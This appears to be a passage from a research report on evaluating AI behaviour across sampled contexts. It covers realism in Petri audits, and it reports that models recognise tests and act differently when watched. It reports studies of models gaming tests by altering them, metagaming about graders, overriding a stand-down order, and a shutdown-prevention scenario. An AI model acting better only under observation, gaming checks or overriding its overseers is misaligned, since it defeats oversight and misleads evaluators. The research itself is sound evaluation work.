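Hong and colleagues also compared essays in their original order with the same sentences in shuffled order. Averaged over the settings they tried, the 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although the researchers had thought a hidden fact might be harder to notice there. Each sentence was still grammatical, so this was a milder change than shuffling words. The researchers, who work for Chroma, which makes software for searching text collections, don't explain the result. If the result holds up, tests with disordered text can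 give scores that are too high, so an evaluator can't assume that unnatural contexts make a test harder.

Random text rarely contains a second answer to the user's question, but real conversations often do, and testing with more random contexts won't correct for this missing distraction. For example, a user planning a trip may give a budget of £500 and raise it to £700 ten messages later. A test with a thousand random contexts could show that the model nearly always finds the budget, without measuring how often it uses the old one after a change.

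### Copying from the context

Words in the context can also influence the answer without being relevant to it. If "Paris is part of France" comes before "Which country is Tokyo in?", a language model gives "France" a higher probability than it would have without the first sentence. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment in 2025. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write it as the change in the log probability of a word *w* when a context *c* comes before a question *q*:

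change = log p(w | c, q) − log p(w | q)

Entrainment means that this change is positive on average for words that appear in *c*. Liu and Chu extended the measure to whole sentences and tested 26 models. The models gave a sentence a higher probability as the answer when it appeared in the context, even if it was false. Larger models were less prone to copying, but the context had a stronger effect on the probability they gave to other answers. Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text, reduced copying without hurting performance. This suggests that copying is at least partly separate from general trouble with long inputs.

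Copying words doesn't explain the results on grammar. Sinha and colleagues found only weak correlations (at most 0.18) between accuracy and how closely the prefix resembled the test sentences in words or structure. Their models seem to have continued a more abstract pattern, in which ungrammatical sentences in the prefix made further ungrammatical ones more likely.

Averaging helps more with copying than with length. One random context may make the model more likely to answer "France" and another "Peru", but these influences tend to even out over many contexts. Averaging doesn't remove the difference between random contexts and real use in how often the relevant words occur. Suppose a coding agent overwrites a colleague's changes in 5% of sessions in which the word "force" hasn't appeared and 15% of those in which it has. If the word appears in 1% of random contexts and 40% of real sessions,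 the random contexts give a rate of 5.1%, however many the evaluator draws, while the rate in real use is 9%.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model may behave oddly on text unlike its usual input. Hase and colleagues (2021) raised this objection about placeholder words, but it applies to every kind of strange context. Its strength depends on how strange the context is for that model.

An unrelated passage before a text may be less unusual for a language model than it looks. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, explain that developers of large language models usually shuffle their training documents, join them with a separator, and cut the result into pieces of fixed length. The model therefore sees many texts that begin in the middle or follow something unrelated, so they argue that a document with its start cut off is normal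 input. By the same reasoning, a single sentence with nothing before it is unusual. The argument concerns models like GPT-2 that have had only this basic training, and it doesn't extend to random tokens.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity explains the shorter reasoning. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on problems that often came with irrelevant text, then tested it with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

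| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,671 | 1,908 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| With further training | 2,869 | 2,806 | 96.1% | 93.8% |

The further training almost eliminated the loss of reasoning, but accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before. Unfamiliarity seems to explain most of the change in length but only a small part of the change in accuracy. Evaluators can't solve the problem with this kind of training, because it changes the model they are supposed to test.

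Very strange inputs can also produce behaviour that would distort a test of conduct. Hong and colleagues asked models to copy long lists in which one word was repeated up to 10,000 times with a single exception. Claude Opus 4 didn't attempt the task in 2.89% of cases, sometimes citing the risk of reproducing copyrighted material. With lists of about 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The strange text was the task itself, so the same might not happen with a normal request after a page of random tokens. If it did, an automatic judge might count the replies as refusals. Ordinary users would never see these refusals, and a larger sample would only estimate their rate more precisely.

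### Checking a particular test

An evaluator can check whether random contexts are good enough for a particular test by comparing them with a sample of real ones of the same lengths. Suppose an agent skips the safety check in 24 of 200 real contexts and 22 of 200 random ones. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% interval of about six points on either side. Narrowing that margin to two points would take about 2,000 contexts of each kind, and by then the evaluator would have collected most of the real conversations that the random contexts were supposed to replace. Random contexts that are good enough for one model may also not be good enough for another, because models differ widely in how they cope with the same irrelevant text.

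## Can models tell constructed contexts from real ones?

A context can make sense and still look like a test. For example, a coding agent may find a colleague's password in the first file it opens, in a tidy project with only three files. If the agent suspects a test and behaves more carefully than it would in ordinary use, its score will be too good.

Averaging over many contexts doesn't remove the effect of a model's suspicion that they are constructed, because it only cancels influences that differ between contexts, and suspicion is likely to push the model in the same direction every time. Constructed contexts also tend to repeat the same giveaways, because a single auditor model often writes every context from instructions that a few researchers wrote to provoke misbehaviour.

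Suppose an agent skips a safety check in 10% of contexts that it takes for real use and 2% of those that it suspects are tests. It suspects a test in 60% of constructed contexts and 5% of real ones. The average rate is then 5.2% in the constructed contexts and 9.6% in real use. If the contexts are otherwise alike, the error is:

μ(Q) − μ(P) = ( g(Q) − g(P) ) × ( s₁ − s₀ )

Here *g* is the share of contexts in which the model suspects a test, *s₁* its average score when it does, and *s₀* its average score when it doesn't. In the example the error is 0.55 × (−8), or −4.4 percentage points. It would be zero if the model suspected a test as often in real use, or if suspicion didn't change its behaviour. Researchers have mostly tried to shrink the first bracket by making tests look more like real use.

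### How Petri builds a scenario

Researchers write Petri's seed instructions in plain English. One example in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) has the auditor pose as a partner in a wealth management firm who wants portfolio recommendations from an AI adviser. The client files have to show that the next day the adviser will get new instructions favouring high-risk investments, because those investments bring in more fees. The auditor also puts the new instructions in a file that the adviser can open, and avoids hinting that anyone can see what the adviser does with its files.

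The auditor invents the rest, including the target's system prompt and tools. If the target refuses or remarks that the situation looks like a test, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. By default, the judge scores 36 dimensions.

Petri's early auditors asked leading questions and gave targets tools with vague names, such as "analyze_documents", without indicating how they might work. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to favour familiar tools such as web search and email, but said the results were still imperfect. These flaws matter because Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

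Rewinding also makes suspicion harder to measure. If the auditor abandons every branch in which the target mentions a test, the last branch will contain few such remarks. Souly and colleagues therefore reported three figures for each audit: suspicion in the last branch, suspicion in any branch, and the average over all branches.

### Cues in the task and in the environment

Souly and colleagues also distinguished two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The task may be suspicious, as when a user gives the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, or the environment may be suspicious, as when a tool returns obviously invented results.

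To isolate the effect of the simulated environment, they compared real Claude Code sessions from their logs with simulated sessions based on the same tasks. The simulator copied Claude Code's system prompt and tools. They showed models one session of each kind and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the same simulator ran sabotage scenarios instead, every model they compared identified the tests more reliably, and the models' explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

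Newer models seem to be harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues seeded each audit with the first user message from one of 50 real Claude Code sessions, so that the audit and the real session had the same task. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 rated the audit as more realistic than the real session less than 20% of the time, even with the better of the study's two techniques for making audits realistic. The two studies used different sessions and simulators, so the comparison is rough.

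A task that looks like a test doesn't necessarily bias the average. If users give the model equally strange tasks in real use, it will treat those as possible tests too, and the first bracket of the formula stays near zero. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answer real harmful requests from WildChat, both models mentioned that they might be in a test, though only in about 1% of cases. For some of the most serious risks, such as an agent sabotaging its developer's research, there may be little or no real use to compare with yet.

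### Supplying real material

Environmental cues are easier to remove. Kissane and colleagues gave the Petri auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They tested this on five debugging scenarios, in which a user asks an agent to fix code without changing the tests, even though one test is impossible to pass. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

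They also looked at the judge's reasons for picking out the audits. When the audits used real material, the judge described them as "too clean" much less often. But it mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

In a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the library. Rewriting the seed with more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it to 19.3%. Giving the auditor real user messages as inspiration did not substantially improve chat audits.

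### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a more general method, critique refinement, which uses the tested model's own sense of what looks real. It works on each of the auditor's actions, such as a user message or a tool result:

1. The auditor drafts its next action.
2. A copy of the tested model reads the conversation so far and the draft, then suggests how to make it look more like real use.
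3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use.
5. The winner goes through steps 2 to 4 again, for a fixed number of rounds.

In the main experiments, the auditor wrote four drafts, put each through two rounds, and entered the four winners in a knockout tournament. Only the overall winner became part of the conversation.

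A second technique, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), improves the environment of coding audits by running the tested model inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, and intercepting the traffic between them. The auditor still invents the user's messages and the tool results, but the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders come from the real tool.

The table gives realism win rates as percentages. The researchers tested critique refinement on 149 seeds covering many kinds of audit, and tested DISH on 12 coding seeds and a rephrased version of each.

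| Tested model | Petri, general seeds | With critique refinement | Petri, coding seeds | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

The relative gains are large, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the audit in well over 90% of comparisons. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the highest win rate on the coding seeds for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

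Critique refinement needs a lot of extra computation, so the researchers checked whether running longer audits would work as well. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches, and selected the most realistic branch. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds.

The method also tends to pull audits away from their purpose. The easiest way to make a sabotage test look like ordinary work is to leave out the opportunity for sabotage. A judge scored how closely each audit followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and less for the other models.

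GPT-5.5's low score came from its role as critic. Its critiques mentioned the seed's specific goal only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Using Opus 4.8 as the critic instead restored most of the lost adherence. The gains in realism persisted where the audit had followed its seed, so they didn't come only from audits that had stopped testing anything.

### What happened to behaviour

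If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, more realistic audits should reveal more misbehaviour. With critique refinement, the average score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

One scenario, in which the target monitors emissions at a power station, helps explain the difference. In the original audit, GPT-5.5 discovered falsified reports, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the refined audit, no emissions exceeded the limit and the plant manager was available, so GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the other decisions to management. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the original audits was drastic action of this kind, and the refined audits rarely gave it a reason to act that way.

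In the other scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The original system prompt was explicit about this, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine requests in a row. The refined prompt read like that of an ordinary online shop, and the user wrote like an ordinary customer. Sonnet 4.6 produced a ranked list of sellers, then wrote on the next turn that it should have refused.

Sonnet 4.6 may have behaved worse because it no longer suspected a test, but it may also have had more trouble recognising the harm. Refined audits were longer, built up more gradually and contained fewer openly harmful requests. Refinement therefore changed the content of the audits as well as their apparent realism, and the scores can't separate the two effects.

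Other attempts to improve realism have had the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes more detailed seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. Together they reduced the suspicion Claude models expressed by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic attributes this to the planted opportunities becoming subtler, so that the models sometimes missed them.

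Kissane and colleagues came closer to changing only the realism, because they kept the debugging task much the same. They found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by altering the tests. This is weak evidence that suspicion doesn't matter, because the judge still picked out about two thirds of the improved audits, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

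### Writing style and simulated users

Some cues have nothing to do with the plot. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing style alone makes models suspect a test. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs. One paragraph in each pair imitated an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, and the other imitated an ordinary user. They attached the paragraphs at random to programming questions and asked models whether they were being evaluated.

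The researcher's style raised the models' probability of answering "evaluation" by 13% to 27%. Even with a system prompt stating that the model was serving real users, the probability ranged from 15% to 55%. Versions that reason before answering were more likely to answer "evaluation" than versions that don't, and cues such as "textbook comprehensiveness" appeared in their reasoning.

The published examples of the two styles also differ in subject (cryptographic keys and social media posts), so style may not explain the whole effect. Asking a model whether something is an evaluation also suggests that it might be one. Still, the result is a problem for generated contexts, because AI researchers write the seeds and language models tend to produce thorough, well-organised text.

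Simulated users differ from people in more than style. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) hired 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent.

For each feature of behaviour, such as politeness, they computed a similarity score:

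similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

*M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the human value. If people express uncertainty in 10% of their messages and a simulator does so in 5%, the score is about 67. The overall index combines these scores with measures of how well the simulator matches people's success rates and opinions of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

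The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without complaining. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. This overestimate would remain even if the tested model could not tell it was being tested. The human participants were also acting, and a customer who had really lost a booking might be even less patient.

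More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, had a higher index than GPT-5.1. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies in which models trained to follow instructions were poor stand-ins for people because their messages were predictable and well structured.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) gives a more favourable result. It used 909 conversations in which people worked with models on mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of a user's background and message style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether ratings are too high overall, so simulated users may be useful for comparing assistants even if they overrate them all.

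### What the measures of realism show

In a variant of critique refinement that scores drafts separately instead of in pairs, Opus 4.7's rate of voiced suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%. The realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model could still pick out the audit in about nine of ten comparisons.

Models may suspect a test without saying so, so counting their remarks gives only a lower bound on how often they suspect one. Evaluators also can't always read the reasoning where such remarks would appear. Souly and colleagues found no mention of testing by GPT-5, but they didn't have access to its reasoning. Among models whose reasoning they could read, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases with reasoning turned on, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation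 as real, so a remark about testing doesn't prove that a model firmly believed it was being tested.

The forced comparison is probably closer to an upper bound because it makes recognition easier. The judge is told that one of the two transcripts is a test and can compare it with a real one, with both available in full. During an audit, the tested model has only its own unfinished conversation. The judge may also rely on differences unrelated to realism. When Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one audit among many WildChat conversations, it mentioned that the audit was much longer than the others.

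A high win rate can also be misleading. In the same variant of critique refinement, Haiku 4.5 rated the original audits as more realistic than real transcripts 66% of the time, and the refined ones 83%. A rate so far above 50% means that Haiku 4.5 distinguished the two kinds of transcript but usually rated the wrong one as more realistic.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used the tested model as the judge because the test could be distorted if that model recognized it. But this makes win rates hard to compare between models. Opus 4.8's win rate of 7% may be lower than Sonnet 4.6's 26% more because Opus 4.8 is a sharper judge than because its audits were less realistic. Kissane and colleagues found that the win rate depended heavily on the choice of judge and very little on the choice of tested model.

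Critique refinement also uses copies of the tested model to improve the audits, so the method and the measure share blind spots, as with BERT in input marginalization. Other models scored spoken suspicion, so its fall is some independent evidence of improvement. The method also lets the tested model influence its own test. To pass, the model could recommend changes that remove the incentive to misbehave. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it in depth.

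### Recognising a test and acting on it

A blatantly harmful request can make a model both suspect a test and refuse, so a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour doesn't show that recognising a test changes what the model does. To test for that effect, researchers have to change the model's suspicion while keeping the request the same.

The results of such experiments are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into models' reasoning and found that stated suspicion of being tested had only a limited effect on behaviour in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed how often models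 complied with harmful requests by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

Knowing how evaluations work can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention being tested. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents describing how evaluations work, and the models then got better safety scores without mentioning tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

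In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied models' broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a response. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, a version of o3 from late in training reasoned this way in 54.9% of cases and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released model, the rates were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

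The 95.2% also shows that thinking about graders doesn't always make a model behave better. A model may recognise that its conduct is being tested but wrongly conclude that the graders want it to follow every instruction. Baek and colleagues propose that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they pick up on what safety researchers expect to find. If so, the second bracket of the formula has the opposite sign, and the averaged score makes the model look worse than it is in ordinary use.

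## What an average over contexts estimates and what it hides

Even if a model never distinguished test contexts from real use, its average score would still depend on how many contexts of each kind the evaluator included. Suppose an assistant breaks one of its operator's rules in 1% of everyday questions, 5% of requests for coding help and 40% of heated role-play. An evaluator who tests equal numbers of each gets an average of 15.3%. If real use consists of 80% everyday questions, 19% coding help and 1% role-play, the actual rate is 2.15%. The 15.3% would be correct for a service whose conversations were split equally among the three kinds, but heated role-play makes up only 1% of this assistant's conversations.

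### Reweighting

An evaluator who knows how often each kind of context occurs in real use can correct the average without running new tests. The evaluator weights each context by its kind's share of real use divided by that kind's share of the test.

| Kind of context | Rate of rule-breaking | Share of test | Share of real use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1% | 33.3% | 80% | 2.40 |
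| Coding help | 5% | 33.3% | 19% | 0.57 |
| Heated role-play | 40% | 33.3% | 1% | 0.03 |

The weighted average is (2.40 × 1% + 0.57 × 5% + 0.03 × 40%) / 3, or 2.15%. Tannenbaum's correction for the two sources of conversations worked the same way.

These weights make the estimate less precise because the role-play contexts now count for almost nothing. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, 300 contexts weighted this way give about as much precision as 148 equally weighted ones.

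That formula doesn't use the scores, and in this example it understates the precision of the reweighted test. With one response per context, the test's standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.84 for 300 contexts drawn at random from real use. The most precise split of 300 contexts would be about 63% everyday questions, 33% coding help and 4% role-play, which includes extra contexts of the kinds where the assistant's behaviour varies most. Its standard error would be 0.73 points, but its dozen or so role-play contexts would be too few to estimate the rate in role-play itself.

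Reweighting can't correct for a kind of context that the test leaves out. If the test has no role-play, averaging the other two kinds by their real shares gives 1.77%. If role-play makes up 1% of use, the true rate is between 1.75% and 2.75%, since the assistant could break a rule in none or all of the role-play conversations. An evaluator can't work out this range without knowing that people use the assistant for role-play.

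The correction also depends on accurate shares of real use. If role-play made up 3% of real use and everyday questions 78%, the rate would be 2.93% instead of 2.15%. The correction can't account for differences within a kind of context either. If the coding contexts in the test are all short and the real ones are mostly long, giving coding help the right total weight doesn't fix that mismatch.

### Sampling situations as well as people

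The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised this problem in the 1940s and 1950s, arguing that experimenters sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations. An experiment with many participants and two or three hand-picked tasks could show how people in general respond to those tasks, but not how they behave elsewhere. He proposed "representative design", in which the experimenter also samples situations from the environment that the conclusions are about. In one study, he had a student estimate the sizes of objects the student happened to be looking at during an ordinary day.

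Herbert Clark made a related statistical argument in a 1973 paper on what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the argument to claims about GPT-4 and retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Two experimenters want to know whether people score higher on some task with nouns or with verbs. One picks nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds significantly higher scores for nouns. The other picks different words and finds significantly higher scores for verbs.

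Both results can be correct for the words tested. The mistake is to generalize to all nouns and verbs from a calculation that allows only for chance differences between people. The experimenters treated the words as a fixed effect, as if the particular choice didn't matter, when they should have treated them as a random effect, because other words could have given a different result.

Contexts pose the same sampling problem as Clark's words. An evaluator who runs two agents 1,000 times in each of 20 contexts will learn very precisely which agent oversteps more often in those 20, but a colleague who uses 20 other contexts may find the opposite with equal precision.

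### Contexts, responses and the standard error

To allow for both sources of chance, the evaluator splits the variance of the scores in two. The between-context variance, σ_b², measures how much the expected score differs from one context to another. The within-context variance, σ_w², measures how much responses differ when the context stays the same. With *C* independently drawn contexts and *R* responses in each, the variance of the averaged score is:

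variance of A = σ_b² / C + σ_w² / (C × R)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose the between-context variance is 0.04 and the within-context variance is 0.16, which is consistent with a behaviour that occurs in about 28% of responses. With 20 contexts and 10 responses in each, the standard error is √(0.002 + 0.0008), or 0.053. Treating all 200 responses as independent would give √(0.2 / 200), or 0.032. The evaluator would report 28% plus or minus 6 points, when the correct margin is about 10.

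| Contexts | Responses per context | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.032 |

Doubling the number of contexts helps much more than doubling the number of responses. With 20 contexts, the standard error can't fall below 0.045, however many responses the evaluator collects. With 200 contexts and one response in each, it is 0.032.

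New contexts can cost much more than new responses, especially if they come from real conversations that someone has to collect and clean. For a fixed budget, the best number of responses per context is:

R = √( (cost of a context / cost of a response) × (σ_w² / σ_b²) )

With the variances above, 10 responses per context is best if producing a context takes 25 times the resources of producing a response. If producing a context takes almost no resources, one response per context is best.

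An evaluator can get a correct standard error without estimating the two variances by averaging the responses within each context, taking the standard deviation of these averages, and dividing by √C. This requires the contexts to be independent. When several contexts come from the same recorded session, as in Lim and Neo's realism comparison, the evaluator should average within sessions and let C be the number of sessions.

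The relative size of the two variances depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 responses to each wording from each model. An automatic system rated the originality of the ideas, and a program counted them.

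| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the request | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and wording | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses to the same wording | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For a single model, the between-context variance combines the effect of the wording with the interaction between wording and model. For originality, it is about four and a half times the within-context variance, but for the number of ideas it is less than half the within-context variance. An evaluator measuring originality would therefore want many wordings and few repeats, while repeats are much more useful for measuring the number of ideas.

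The shares also depend on the wordings chosen. Five of the ten wordings used strategies such as an example or a creative persona, and only four were small changes such as spelling errors. Wording would probably have accounted for a smaller share if all ten had been small changes.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of responses. The first misbehaves 10% of the time in every context, while the second always misbehaves in 10% of contexts and never in the rest. If a user asks the model to try again in the same conversation, the first model will misbehave both times in only 1% of cases. The second will do so in 10% of cases, because whenever it misbehaves once in a context, it does so again.

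The patchy model's average is also harder to estimate. With 20 contexts and 10 responses in each, the standard error is 2.1 points for the steady model and 6.7 for the patchy one. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 contexts triggers the patchy model's misbehavior, in which case it would score zero. With only one response per context, the evaluator couldn't tell the models apart, because each would misbehave in about a tenth of the contexts.

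For these reasons, some researchers want test results to include the worst case, a quantile, or the spread of scores across contexts. A quantile is the score below which a given share of contexts fall. The worrying quantiles are the low ones for accuracy and the high ones for a rate of misbehaviour.

All three figures need enough responses per context. With ten responses in each context, even the steady model's observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points from chance alone. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting σ_w² / R from the variance of the observed rates.

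The worst case is harder to correct. The steady model's true rate of misbehavior is 10% in every context, but with ten responses per context, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the 20 contexts shows three or more misbehaving responses. The worst observed rate would therefore usually be 30% or more. Adding contexts can also raise the true worst rate among those sampled but never lower it, so worst cases from tests with different numbers of contexts aren't comparable. A quantile doesn't have this problem, but 20 contexts provide little information about the worst 5%.

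Quantiles depend on the context distribution as much as averages do. In the rule-breaking example, the rate is 1% for the kind of conversation that makes up 80% of real use and 5% for the kind that makes up another 19%, so the 90% quantile is 5%. In the test with equal shares, the 90% quantile is 40%. An evaluator who replaces the average with a quantile therefore still has to find out what people use the assistant for.

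A confidence interval around the average can also mislead readers about how much the model's behavior varies between contexts, because the interval narrows as the evaluator adds contexts, even if that variation is large. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, address the same problem for models ranked over many tasks. Their interval predicts where a model would rank on a new task from the same source, and in simulations its width barely changed as they added tasks.

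They also warn that such a summary can hide differences. In a comparison of 44 models that make predictions from tables of data, two top-ranked models had identical intervals, but one had an uncertain rank on most datasets, while the other's rank was precise on some and uncertain on others.

### Prompt templates as contexts

Much of the research on spread concerns prompt templates, the instructions an evaluator puts around a test question. Here the question is the fixed text and the template is its context. Early work found that small changes in a template could change accuracy substantially. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, gave models film reviews with questions such as "May you find this movie review positive?" and changed only the verb. The average accuracy of OPT 30B, a model from 2022, was 82.3% with "may" and 66.0% with "might". Accuracy had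 no general relation to how predictable a prompt was, so more natural wording didn't reliably help.

Mizrahi and colleagues argued that the right summary depends on who will use it, and proposed three:

- Maximum performance is the model's score with its best template. It suits a company that will choose one template and use it for every request. The company should check the chosen template on new questions, because the best score in a sample is partly luck.
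- Average performance is the mean over all templates. It suits a developer who wants to describe how a new model copes with varied wording.
- The combined score is maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)). It suits a platform with many uses, where a model should be both capable and consistent.

The same model can score high on one of these summaries and low on another. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best template but only 0.17 on average, which gives a combined score of about 0.32. A hypothetical model that scored 0.40 with every template would have a lower maximum but a higher combined score, 0.40.

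Mizrahi and colleagues used paraphrases written by a language model, and people judged about 10% of them wrong on one set of tasks and 16% on another. Removing the wrong ones barely changed how the evaluated models ranked on any of the three summaries.

### How PromptEval reduces the cost

Running every question with every template takes a lot of compute. An evaluator who wants only the average can instead draw a random template for each question. Estimating quantiles takes more work, because they depend on the score of each template. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates these scores from a small share of the possible runs.

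It uses a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from incomplete results. In PromptEval, templates take the place of students. Template *i* has a quality θᵢ and question *j* has a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

If a template has a quality of 1, the probability is 0.73 for a question of difficulty 0 and 0.27 for one of difficulty 2. The procedure has four steps:

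1. Choose a template from those with the fewest runs so far, and pair it with a question that also has few runs and that it hasn't met yet. Score the answer, and repeat until the budget runs out.
2. Fit the qualities and difficulties to the results. For the simple versions of the method, this takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. For each template, keep the observed results, fill in the missing ones with the predicted probabilities, and take the average.
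4. Sort the template averages and read off the median or any other quantile.

Suppose a model has tried ten of a test's 100 questions with one template and answered seven correctly. If the predicted probabilities of a correct answer on the other 90 add up to 54, the template's estimated score is (7 + 54) / 100, or 61%.

With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template is tested on only two questions, so its plain average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. These averages would vary widely even if the templates were all equally good. To fill in the missing results, PromptEval uses results from other templates to estimate how hard the two questions were. Versions that also use features of the template's text, such as colons and line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning, generally did better.

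Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 15 models with 100 templates for MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They could accurately estimate quantiles across all 100 templates with as many runs as it takes to test two templates on every question. The median needed the fewest runs, and extreme quantiles needed more, as expected, since they depend on a handful of templates. For consumer products, they suggest reporting the 5% quantile as a measure of performance for people who don't know how to word a request well.

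The MMLU results were less alarming than those of earlier studies. Scores averaged over all 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. But within a single subject, a model's scores on its best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points.

### Global and local variance

PromptEval's simple formula assumes that a template which is better for one question is better for all of them. This assumption may work well enough for estimating template averages, but it leaves out the interaction between context and fixed text.

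Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures how much such averages can hide. Global variance concerns differences between the average scores of templates. Local variance concerns how much the score on a single question changes from one template to another. To compare them, Sadrieh uses spans. The global span is the gap between the best and worst template averages. The local span is the gap between the best and worst scores on each question, averaged over the questions. Then:

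interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

Suppose a model gets only the first 50 of 100 questions right with one template and only the last 50 right with another. Its accuracy is 50% with either template, so the global span is 0, but the choice of template determines whether it gets each question right. The local span and the interaction fraction are both 1. If the same templates were best and worst for every question, the fraction would be 0.

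Sadrieh trained small Llama and Qwen models in various ways and tested them on 11 datasets. The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so comparing the best and worst templates would have missed more than half of the variation on individual questions. The fraction was lower for the larger model in each family, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models. The local span also tends to grow with the number of templates, because one odd answer can widen it.

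The same thing can happen in a test of conduct. An evaluator might try 50 requests in each of 20 conversations and find that the agent oversteps in 4% of responses in every conversation. The context then seems to make no difference, even if the agent oversteps on different requests in each conversation. To see those differences, the evaluator needs a table of results for each request in each conversation.

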